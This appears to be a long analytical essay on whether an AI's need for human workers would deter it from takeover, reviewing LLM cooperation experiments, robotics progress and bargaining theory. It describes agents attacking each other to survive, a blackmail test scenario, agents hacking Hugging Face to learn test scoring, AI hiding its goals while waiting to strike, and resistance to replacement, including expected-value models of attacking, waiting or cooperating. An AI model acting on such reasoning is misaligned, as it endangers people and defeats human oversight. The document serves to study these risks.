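Across eight models, general capability did not predict performance (a correlation of 0.16, far from statistically significant). Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of the best possible output. OpenAI's o3 reached 17%, although the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered all requests automatically, o3 rose to 95%, so it could do the work. When software made the requests and the models only had to answer them, o3 reached 15%. But o3-mini fell to 17% in that condition, so the original gap between the two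 models does not show that o3 was much less likely to share when asked.

A small bonus for sharing made the unhelpful models more cooperative. In the basic version, withholding information neither helped nor hurt the agent itself, so the experiment tested whether models adopt the goal they are given, not whether they protect something they need.

Other results also suggest that the way a company trains its models matters more than how capable they are. Many come from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates between 69.0% and 71.5% for four Anthropic models and between 1.5% and 6.3% for OpenAI's two newest small models. Differences between developers accounted for more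 of the variation than differences in model size, reasoning ability or generation.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a more hopeful picture of newer models, which leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. Cooperation also depends on the setting. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when given one past round and 25% when given 80, while three other models stayed at or near 100%. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated the spread of successful strategies, and selfish ones came to dominate the larger groups in all three games.

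### Models under threat

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a grid where every step uses energy and an agent with none left dies. The instructions did not mention survival. In one test, two agents began side by side with 20 units of energy each and no other energy source. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and each of the two Gemini models in 50%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. When the prompt described the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17%.

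In another test, the agents were told to fetch treasure on the far side of a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in a third of trials, though it always obeyed when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro obeyed every time despite the poison.

Masumori and Ikegami link aggression to larger models, but their figures give only limited support for this. All the percentages are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per model. The starving agents did not depend on each other, so an attacker lost nothing it needed. The experiment would have been a better test of the dependence argument if the victim had been the only agent that could produce more energy.

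| Experiment and measure | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Piatti and colleagues, runs that preserved the resource | Claude 3 Haiku, 0% | Claude 3 Opus, 47% |
| Piatti and colleagues, runs that preserved the resource | Llama-3-8B, 0% | Llama-3-70B, 0% |
| Yadav and colleagues, share of best possible output | o3-mini, 50% | o3, 17% |
| Yadav and colleagues, share of best possible output | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 31% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 79% |
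| Masumori and Ikegami, attacks when starving | GPT-4o-mini, 0% | GPT-4o, 83% |
| Masumori and Ikegami, attacks when starving | GPT-4.1-mini, 0% | GPT-4.1, 0% |
| Masumori and Ikegami, obeyed despite the poison | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 33% | Claude Sonnet 4, 100% |

The comparisons give mixed results, partly because the experiments measure different things. Preserving a lake takes foresight, while walking into poison on command shows obedience and little concern for survival.

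Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) studied threats in an office setting. According to passages reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), models from every major developer Anthropic tested were at least sometimes willing to do harm when they had enough autonomy and faced an obstacle to their goals. In one scenario, a model could use blackmail to prevent something that was about to happen. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time. The scenario tested how models respond to an immediate obstacle, so it provides little evidence about whether they would look after people they needed for years.

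### Steadiness on long tasks

An AI that foresees every consequence could still act erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when the model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

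Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. For example, when Sonnet 4 was asked the same question about being disconnected several times, it gave a different response almost every time.

Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect future AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

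That would weaken the capability argument, because a takeover would probably require a long series of well-coordinated actions. It would also weaken premise 4, because maintaining a power grid and its workforce for decades is a long task too. An AI might understand that it needs people and still occasionally act erratically and harm them.

However, a model can have a higher share of erratic errors and still make fewer of them. Suppose a weaker model makes 40 errors in 100 decisions, half of them erratic, and a stronger model makes 10, of which 80% are erratic. The stronger model is more incoherent by this measure but makes only 8 erratic errors, against 20 for the weaker one. The larger Qwen3 models did make fewer errors overall. The measure is also based on wrong answers to set tasks, so we cannot infer from it how steadily an AI would pursue a goal of its own.

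### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cyber skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined in. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026).

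In one sense the attack backfired on the systems that carried it out, because OpenAI slowed down their training. But the agents seem to have been focused on the test, and there is no sign that having OpenAI train more models was one of their goals, so the pause may not have set back anything they were pursuing. OpenAI was also worried that month about the cyber abilities of an unreleased model, so the attack may not have been the only reason for the pause.

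In this case, people chose to hold back the training, though they could still run the data centres. The dependence argument predicts a different rebound, in which an AI loses power or repairs because it has hurt people whose work it needs.

The incident is also weak evidence about a superintelligence. All the agents came from one test, so their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 700. A far more capable AI might have foreseen the pause and left Hugging Face alone, as premise 4 implies, but it might equally have responded by taking more care to hide the attack.

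### How intelligent people behave

People are the only examples of general intelligence at the human level. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) grouped people by intelligence test score and had the members of each group play repeated games with one another. Intelligence had a large positive effect on cooperation in the long run. The effect was strong in games such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a player has to give up a quick gain to avoid a later loss.

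The result supports the part of premise 4 about foresight and steadiness, because the players did not need to care about each other to benefit from cooperating. But they were also equals, since each could punish a betrayal in the next round and neither could make the other unnecessary. The study covers differences among people, which are tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence.

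Outside the laboratory, people often damage ecosystems they know they need. Canada closed its cod fishery off Newfoundland in 1992 after overfishing destroyed most of the stock, even though the crews depended on the fish for their living. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues trace the standard explanation to the economist H. Scott Gordon, who showed in 1954 that open competition for a fishery eliminates the gains that coordinated fishing would preserve. A crew that holds back may leave more fish for its rivals.

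More intelligent crews would not necessarily escape this problem, because each might foresee the collapse and still have no reason to be the only one to stop. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that some communities preserve their fisheries and pastures for generations, helped by monitoring and by penalties that increase with repeated offences. Competing AIs that relied on the same human workers would need similar rules and a way to enforce them on each other, although a single AI in control of every network would have no rivals to race against.

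## What capability adds: attacking, waiting or cooperating

Greater foresight helps an AI notice when harming people would damage the networks it depends on. But a more capable AI can also do more for itself, so it loses less when people stop working for it. Whether extra intelligence makes the AI safer depends partly on which effect is larger.

### The capability argument in full

If two AIs have the same final goal, the more capable one has more options, since it can carry out plans that the other could not devise, and each plan is more likely to succeed. It is also better at hiding plans that people would stop if they knew about them.

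For example, suppose an AI that wants paperclips can either buy enough wire to make 100 or try to seize a steelworks and make 1,000. If the seizure has a 5% chance of success and failure yields nothing, the attempt would produce only 50 paperclips on average, so the AI buys the wire. If greater capability raises the chance to 50%, the average rises to 500, so the AI attempts the seizure. Its goal is the same in both cases. It bought the wire at first because the seizure was likely to fail, not out of concern for the owners.

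In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues argue that greater capability makes people more likely to lose control of an AI and makes the consequences more severe. An AI needs certain abilities to escape human control, and others, such as controlling robots, would increase the harm it could do afterwards. The researchers expect the risk to rise steadily, because AI systems are already superhuman at some tasks and still poor at others.

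They also distinguish intelligence from what they call affordances, the actions open to an agent. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and still have hardly any effect on the world. The capability argument is therefore about intelligence that an AI can use, and an AI with little access to money, machines or people would be less dangerous than its intelligence alone suggests.

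Bengio and colleagues reason that an AI weaker than people could rationally hide its own goals and pretend to share people's goals until it was able to act on its own. We could then learn little from years of good behaviour about whether an AI was content to cooperate or was waiting for a better opportunity.

Bengio and colleagues apply the same reasoning to an AI's need for people. An AI with a strong goal of self-preservation would want to be certain that nobody could switch it off. If it could, it might rationally stop depending on people and then prevent them from disabling it. A deal with people might benefit both sides while the AI was too weak to take over, but Bengio and colleagues expect it would probably last only until the AI was strong enough.

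So a self-preserving AI has a reason to stop depending on people, but other reasons may outweigh it. Replacing the people who run power stations and make chips would take a lot of resources, and the attempt might alarm them. To predict what the AI would do, we need to compare everything it could gain and lose.

### When seeking power would be worthwhile

In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the conditions under which an AI would "go rogue", that is, seek power in harmful ways its developers did not intend.

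Some of the conditions concern agency. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently and consider plans that involve taking power. It must also care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to gain power and use it.

Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet these conditions, or something close to them, because customers want systems that can run a company or carry out a scientific project. He is less sure about the remaining condition, that going rogue must be the AI's best option overall.

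He illustrates the comparison with an employee who is thinking of hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on four things:

- how satisfied she is with her present job and salary
- how much she wants $10 million and a life on the run
- how much she dislikes lying and stealing
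- how badly she wants to avoid getting caught

Carlsmith calls these satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion in the case of an AI. People can influence the decision by shaping what the AI wants or by changing its options, as societies reduce crime by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making theft difficult. An AI's need for people changes its options by making a victory over them less useful.

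According to Carlsmith, this decision is simpler in the classic argument for expecting AI takeover, because the AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI can ignore the consequences of failure, since it will almost certainly succeed. Its inhibitions also matter less, because it can probably find a method it does not object to. It will then take over if it judges the result even slightly better than the best alternative.

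A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's analysis, objected that a takeover could be possible and easy without being rational. The commenter's values differ somewhat from almost everyone else's, yet the rest of the world has not violently disempowered him or her. Another reader replied that a takeover need not be violent. The objection still applies to the weakest step in the classic argument, because even an AI that was certain to win would have reason to take over only if it preferred the result to what it already gets by cooperating.

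Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligence could take over easily if AI improves very fast. But he does not think this is obvious, because many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and people could use them to limit the superintelligence's options.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can combine the AI's chance of winning with its need for people. All the numbers are invented for illustration. Let

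- *C* be the expected value to the AI of lasting cooperation with people
- *W* be the value of a victory after which it keeps running
- *p* be its chance of winning
- *s* be its chance of keeping itself running afterwards

Failure is worth 0, and so is a victory after which the networks stop. Attacking is then better than cooperating if

*p* × *s* × *W* > *C*

Suppose that *W* is 100 and *C* is 20. An AI with a 90% chance of winning but only a 5% chance of maintaining itself afterwards can expect

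0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5

This is well below 20, so the AI holds back even though it would probably win. The dependence argument predicts exactly this. If the AI could maintain itself with a probability of 90%, attacking would be worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 81

and the AI would attack.

An AI that still needs people may expect to need them less later on. Suppose that it has a 60% chance of surviving, with its goals intact, until *s* reaches 0.9. If people will otherwise shut it down or retrain it first, which is worth 0 to the AI, then waiting is worth

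0.6 × 81 = 48.6

The AI therefore does better by waiting than by attacking now or committing itself to cooperation. Waiting remains better than cooperation as long as the AI's chance of lasting until then is above 20/81, or about 25%. The true value of waiting is higher than in the model, which leaves out whatever the AI earns from people in the meantime.

While it waits, the AI behaves much as a cooperative one would. It keeps the power stations staffed and the technicians paid, because it would be foolish to damage the networks before it can manage alone.

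Greater intelligence can still make people safer here. Suppose the AI thinks that its chance of maintaining itself is 0.5 when the true figure is 0.05. It expects an attack to be worth

0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45

so it attacks. In all likelihood it wins and then stops running, after doing immense damage to people. A more intelligent AI would have known that the attack was really worth 4.5 and would not have made it.

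But better judgement can also correct a mistake that was protecting people. If *s* is really 0.9, an AI that believes it is 0.05 holds back, while an AI with a more accurate estimate would attack. So knowing *s* accurately makes an AI safer only when *s* is low.

The value of cooperation matters as much as the need for people. If *C* were 90, even the AI that could expect 81 from an attack would cooperate, and it would attack only if that expected value rose above 90. In Carlsmith's case of the very easy takeover, *p* and *s* both equal 1, so an attack is worth 100 and the AI attacks unless cooperation is worth at least that much.

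At the other extreme, cooperation may be worth almost nothing to the AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI that knows a new version will soon replace it might act urgently, even if it isn't certain its plan will work. Suppose the coming replacement lowers *C* to 2 and makes waiting impossible. An attack worth 4.5 is then the AI's best option, even though the AI knows it needs people and the attack fails or destroys the AI's own networks more than 95% of the time.

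| Situation | Attack now | Wait | Cooperate | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs people and always will | 4.5 | no gain | 20 | Cooperate |
| Needs people now but expects not to later | 4.5 | 48.6 | 20 | Wait |
| Can maintain itself | 81 | no gain | 20 | Attack |
| Can maintain itself, cooperation very valuable | 81 | no gain | 90 | Cooperate |
| Needs people but greatly underestimates this | 45 expected, 4.5 in fact | no gain | 20 | Attack by mistake |
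| Needs people and faces replacement | 4.5 | impossible | 2 | Attack in desperation |

Setting the value of failure at 0 ignores any aversion the AI has to failing. If failure is instead worth −50, the value of attacking falls from 4.5 to about −43 for the AI that needs people, but only from 81 to 71.5 for the AI that can maintain itself. Penalties for failure therefore deter weak AIs much more than strong ones. Inhibitions about lying and violence can deter both. If the self-sufficient AI disliked these necessary parts of an attack so much that victory was worth only 20 to it, attacking would be worth about 16, and it would cooperate.

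Another assumption of the model is that people stop working once the AI wins. But an AI that took control quietly and kept paying the workers could have a high *s* while still needing millions of people. Open fighting might also destroy power lines and chip factories, which would lower *s* even for an AI with plenty of robots.

*C* would probably change with capability too. A more capable AI would have more to sell, so it might earn more from cooperation, but it might also need less of what people offer in return. Carlsmith thinks other powerful AIs could help people keep one AI in check, but that relying on them would leave people vulnerable if the AIs worked together, or if each stopped taking instructions.

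Finally, the AI is the only decision-maker in the model. In reality, people also decide whether to attack, by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Mutual dependence as leverage

The people an AI needs can also switch it off. If they went on strike, they would show both how much the AI depends on them and how dangerous they are to it.

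*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, assesses arguments that treat this power as a safeguard. Blake Richards and co-authors made the dependence argument in 2023, comparing a superintelligence's need for people with people's need for oxygen-producing plants. They added that a takeover would require a fully automated economy, which was still far off, so people would have many chances to reconsider.

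Swoboda and colleagues reply that these chances are much less useful once a superintelligence exists. It could become so embedded in power grids, financial networks and communications that switching it off would cause widespread disruption. They place more hope in not building it, although people would have to recognise the danger in advance and cooperate to avoid it.

They also argue that a superintelligence could probably acquire resources without human help, for example by making money on financial markets. This part of the reply is weaker, because people would still have to make the chips and do the repairs that the AI paid for.

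The point about disruption is stronger, and it would apply even to an AI of modest intelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would lose 50 units by switching off an AI because it runs their banks and hospitals. If the AI takes 10 units from them, they lose less by letting it keep the 10 than by switching it off. If backup systems cut the loss from a shutdown to 5, people could credibly threaten to switch the AI off over a theft of 10.

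People would also have to think about future thefts. If they expected to lose another 10 units every year, switching the AI off would become worthwhile, because six years of thefts would exceed the one-time loss from switching it off. A cautious AI might therefore stop after the first theft, or steal so little at a time that people never agreed on when to act.

In this example, each side can hurt the other and would suffer for doing so. Bengio and colleagues compare such situations to nuclear deterrence, in which peace is stable as long as each country knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction. That stability disappears if one side finds a way to destroy the other with high certainty. An AI's need for people adds a deterrent that requires no threats or retaliation, because an AI that killed them would lose its electricity anyway. Like nuclear deterrence, this works only while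 the AI has no way around it.

Bengio and colleagues think AI is more like an invasive species than a predator, since developers design it to do the work that people now do. An invasive species may take over a native species' place in an ecosystem. A predator occupies a different place from its prey and depends on them, so it cannot survive if it hunts them to extinction. AI currently resembles both, because it depends on electricians as a predator depends on prey, while companies are trying to build machines that could do an electrician's job.

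### Why both sides might reject a good bargain

If fighting would harm both sides so much, they have a reason to reach an agreement instead. In a 1995 paper, "Rationalist Explanations for War", the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states sometimes fail to do so. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with two imaginary countries, Strongland and Weakville, where Strongland has an 80% chance of winning a war between them.

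Suppose the two are disputing territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by going to war (these two numbers are added here). Strongland can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war and Weakville 20 − 10 = 10. Any division that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon called such a set of divisions the bargaining range.

He identified two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their own strength and determination and a reason to bluff about it, so they may disagree about which bargains are better than war. Or they may agree on a good bargain but be unable to trust each other to keep it, which is the commitment problem. *The puzzle of war* adds that real wars also come from irrational leaders and unreasonable preferences.

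Shifts in power often cause commitment problems. To adapt the example, suppose people and an AI are dividing resources worth 100, nearly all of which lies in future years. This year the AI still depends heavily on people, so it has only a 30% chance of winning a conflict. Next year, when it needs them less, it will have a 90% chance. A conflict would cost each side 10 in either year.

| | People expect from conflict | The AI expects from conflict | Bargains that people and the AI both prefer |
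|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 70 − 10 = 60 | 30 − 10 = 20 | People get between 60 and 80 |
| Next year | 10 − 10 = 0 | 90 − 10 = 80 | People get between 0 and 20 |

A conflict this year would give people 60 and the AI 20. Both would be better off with an agreement that gave people 65 and the AI 35. But next year the AI could expect 80 from a conflict, so it would have no reason to accept 35. People can foresee that they would end up with at most 20 under any agreement, so they attack this year.

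Even if the AI sincerely intends to keep its promise, people cannot rely on that promise once keeping it no longer serves the AI. In this example, people start the conflict because they expect the AI to stop needing them. An AI that foresaw the attack would have a reason to hide its progress or strike first.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes this as a security dilemma. People fear that AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects people to try to shut it down, so each may have a reason to strike first even if both would prefer to cooperate.

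In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs with roughly human-level power whose goals conflict with those of people. He expects unusually severe information problems. People find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they reach decisions. No such conflict has happened before, and each side might analyse the same evidence very differently.

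Goldstein argues that power shifts are also likely. AI capabilities grow, sometimes suddenly, as developers add data and computing power, and AI systems might eventually improve themselves, so any agreement based on the present balance of power could soon be out of date. AI Safety Book, an online textbook, also lists power shifts among the factors that could lead people and AIs to fight instead of negotiating.

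Goldstein adds a commitment problem about limiting a war once it has started. Human enemies have sometimes agreed to spare civilians or cities, partly because each side has its own. An AI may have neither, so the two sides would lack an obvious shared rule. People would give up more than the AI by agreeing to spare data centres and power stations, because the ability to switch these off is their main source of leverage.

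To address these causes, he proposes measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how far they increase, and building AIs that analyse information as people do. He also suggests giving AIs physical territory or letting them take part in democratic politics. Limiting capability would help the most in the example above, because if the AI's chance of prevailing stayed at 30%, both sides could keep to the 65–35 division. But rival companies and countries would all have to respect the limit. If AIs could vote, one that can copy itself could soon outvote everyone else unless the law counted its copies as one citizen.

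Goldstein does not apply the model to AIs that are dramatically stronger than people. He compares that case to people stepping on anthills, where the stronger side loses so little that it has no reason to bargain. But a side's losses in a conflict also depend on whether it needs the other side. People would be more careful around anthills if they needed ants to keep their electricity on. Likewise, a vastly superior AI would have a reason to bargain with human technicians while it needed them.

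### Contracts between people and AIs

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AGIs should have the legal right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm done to them. The law already gives these rights to corporations as well as human beings. The proposal is meant to protect people and does not depend on whether AIs are conscious.

Under current law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI therefore has a reason to resist being replaced, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein conclude that people and AGIs would probably face a prisoner's dilemma in which betrayal means attacking the other side.

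In an example with invented payoffs, people and the AI each get 3 if they leave each other alone. If one side attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If both attack, each gets 1. Attacking yields 5 instead of 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 instead of 0 against a hostile one, so both attack and each gets 1.

The AI's need for people would change only its own payoffs. Suppose that attacking peaceful people gives the AI 2 instead of 5, because many of its networks would fail. It would then prefer peace if people were peaceful. But people would still gain 5 by shutting down a peaceful AI. The AI would expect this and fight back, since it gets 1 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing. An AI that knows it needs people may therefore still end up in conflict with them if they do not need it.

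If people also depended on the AI, so that shutting it down gave them a payoff of only 2 as well, each side would do best to stay peaceful as long as it expected the other to. The disruption that makes an AI hard to switch off could therefore help keep the peace, but it would also make people less able to resist gradual demands.

Salib and Goldstein expect trade to have a similar effect. People might give an AI computing power to use for its own goals in return for a cure for a deadly cancer. Each side would value what it received more than what it gave up, and billions of such exchanges could eventually create enormous wealth. Suppose the prospect of trade adds 4 to each side's payoff from peace, raising it from 3 to 7. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5, because it ends the trade, so neither side gains from attacking first.

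These payoffs still do not guarantee peace. A side that expects to be attacked can expect 1 from attacking and 0 from staying peaceful, so fear alone could start a conflict that neither side wanted. Goldstein's concern about information still applies, because trade gives each side a reason to stay peaceful but does not necessarily convince the other side that it will.

Salib and Goldstein consider some simpler legal changes and reject them. Threatening AGIs with punishment would add little, because they already expect people to switch them off. A right not to be arbitrarily shut down would help the AI only by making people worse off, and people could not credibly promise to respect it as AI became more capable. A treaty not to destroy each other would not work either, because if one side broke it, the other would not survive to enforce it. Small contracts avoid this problem because a court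 can enforce each one, and neither side has to risk everything on a single promise.

In the earlier model, these rights would raise *C*. This would help with the desperate AI in particular, since an AI that owned property and could expect to keep trading would have something to lose. It would also give the patient AI a reason to keep cooperating, if trade were valuable enough.

However, the same rights might raise *s*. An AI that could own property could buy power plants, robots and factories, which would make it less dependent on people. Suppose that legal rights raised *C* from 20 to 50 while the AI's purchases raised *s* from 0.05 to 0.9. Attacking would then be worth 81, more than the AI could gain by cooperating, and it would have legally acquired everything it needed. Rights would make people safer only if they increased the value of cooperation by more than they increased the value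 of an attack. The law could restrict what AIs may own, and Salib and Goldstein also consider imposing legal duties on AGIs, but each restriction would make trade less valuable to the AI.

It is also unclear whether people would still have anything worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labour could keep its value for longer than many expect, at first because people would still be better at some tasks and later through comparative advantage. The fate of Britain's working horses suggests that this may not be enough, since trade can remain possible at a price too low to live on. Salib and Goldstein also write that the rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still happen in many ways.

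Salib discussed the proposal on the podcast AXRP (2025), including whether companies could profit from making AIs with rights, whether such rights are compatible with safety measures, and what counts as a single AI. These are serious practical problems. A company has less reason to spend billions on training an AI that will keep its own earnings. If AIs had a right to refuse retraining, developers could not correct a dangerous system, although the rights to contract, own property and sue do not obviously include a right to refuse. If an AI signs a contract and then runs as a thousand copies, a court would have to decide which copies owe the work and which own the pay.

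Courts also need people or institutions that can make the losing party comply. Early on, these enforcers could seize an AI's assets or order a data centre to disconnect it. An AI that could safely ignore them would keep its contracts only if it valued its reputation and future trade more than what it could take by breaking them.

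## How an AI could stop needing people, and what would then restrain it

Premise 1 of the dependence argument, that only people can keep the AI's networks working, is true today. It will stop being true once machines can do all of that work, and companies are already trying to build such machines for commercial reasons.

### What self-sufficiency requires

The idea of self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself if every human died, comes from a January 2026 post by Cotra. Her definition includes the chips, power supply, factories and robots that the AI relies on. She proposed it as a clearer milestone than AGI, because people can disagree endlessly about what AGI means.

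Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to operate many robots that repaired power lines, servers and buildings. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fitted on the same chips. Later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods they would also have to deal with shortages, pollution from their own industry and rare events such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

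An AI could still need people even if it were able to do their work. Suppose an AI could run every power station with robots, but the robots had not been built and people still did the work. If those people died, the power might fail before the AI could build the robots. People could therefore keep Premise 1 true for longer by keeping these jobs.

Cotra doubts that this would delay self-sufficiency by much. She expects the AI industry to adopt the technology within a couple of years of it becoming possible, because the industry is lightly regulated and keen on automation. AI companies could also take over slower parts of their supply chain. She expects a period in which people still do some of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable they are. An AI deciding whether to attack, wait or cooperate might also be unsure whether it still needs them.

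### Three routes

One route is general-purpose robots, which could do many kinds of physical work. Cotra expects the automation of physical work to follow the same pattern as that of mental work. Programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess, with a separate method for each. Later, systems trained on very broad data learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time.

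An AI could also replace people with specialised automation, such as robot arms on a factory floor and self-driving trucks. The consultancy Deloitte predicted that the world would have up to 5.5 million industrial robots by 2026, far more than humanoid ones. But each machine can do only a few tasks, and people still bring it parts and repair it.

The most speculative route is very small machines based on biology. Cotra imagines a superintelligent AI directing people and robots in laboratory research until it had designed something like bacteria, which could copy itself within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. If one such machine copied itself every five hours, ten days would allow 48 doublings:

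2^48 ≈ 280 trillion machines

A shortage of raw materials would slow this down long before then, but producing the machines would hardly be an obstacle compared with designing them. Lee thinks a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, though he says it might take decades and quite different technology. He compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch.

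### The obstacles for robots

Cotra and Lee spent most of their June 2026 conversation on robots. Lee first questioned whether robots could match the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Collier, the moderator, mentioned the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers do not yet have the sensors to record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot. Others reply that robots could use different senses, as self-driving cars use lidar and radar to make up for what their cameras miss.

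Cotra thinks the software that controls robots is a bigger limit than their bodies. Robot hands are also improving. According to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, a spin-off of the robot maker AgiBot has introduced a hand with touch sensing over its whole surface, and has made more than 15,000 dexterous hands of various kinds. We can't tell from this whether the hands could do a technician's work. But Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

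He is more worried about durability. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years and heals when it is cut. He says a typical prototype costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on a charge and needs repair after a few days. Prices have already fallen far below that. The G1, a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree, starts at $13,500, according to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026). But it is only 127 centimetres tall and still runs for about two hours.

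There is little public evidence on how long such robots last in hard daily use. Xataka's *Cada dato que conocemos sobre el dominio de mercado de China* describes a trial in which eight AgiBot robots worked around the clock for six days beside a tablet computer production line. That is a good result for such machines, but six days is far too short to show that they could replace workers for years.

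Durability also determines how many robots an AI would have. Once production is steady,

working robots = robots made per year × average life in years

A million new robots a year would maintain a workforce of five million if each lasted five years, but only about 19,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would make them last longer, but people or machines would have to do the repairs.

### How many robots there are

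Estimates of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 vary widely. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 worldwide, nearly 300% more than a year earlier, and Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). A Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. The head of a Chinese industry body put the figure at more than 40,000, according to 廖's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026).

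Companies shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to over 38,000, according to Counterpoint figures in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reported that China expects to produce more than 100,000 in 2026. One Chinese company told the newspaper that it had doubled its total output from 5,000 to 10,000 robots in two weeks.

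Most of these robots do little of the work an AI would need. Counterpoint found that most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in places like parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still testing whether the machines were useful. Xataka reported an estimate by Alex Zhou, founder of a company that makes robot hands, that only a few thousand of the roughly 20,000 humanoid robots installed in 2025 did real work.

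If output started at 100,000 a year and doubled every year, it would pass 100 million after ten years. Xataka also cites a slower projection from the Bank of America Institute, which expects ten million a year by 2035. That would still require growth of about 86% a year from the 2025 level.

Lee does not rule out such growth. He estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the necessary human characteristics to between 100 million and a billion affordable, easily repaired robots. But he does not think such a prototype exists yet. Cotra points out that the two therefore disagree more about whether the trend has started than about whether to extrapolate it.

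### Knowledge and the last 1%

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories working again, because much of what the workers know has never been written down.

Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this knowledge, so an AI might already have it by the time it needed it. She adds that a more generally intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Trial and error would suit chip production better than running a power grid.

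Collier asked whether chip makers had a strong reason to automate. Lee was unsure, because he expected that factories had already automated most of their routine work and kept people mainly to fix machines. Cotra replied that the main gain would be to build more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes many of the most advanced chips, already can't produce as many as AI companies want. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but suspected that a shortage of tacit knowledge was preventing companies from building them. If he is right, companies have the most reason to capture the very knowledge that protects people.

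Automation may also leave a small part of nearly every job to people. Lee says a simple fixed robot can often do 90% of a task if a person puts a box of parts beside it, so a humanoid robot that could fetch its own parts isn't worth buying. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire people for the rest and then expand production.

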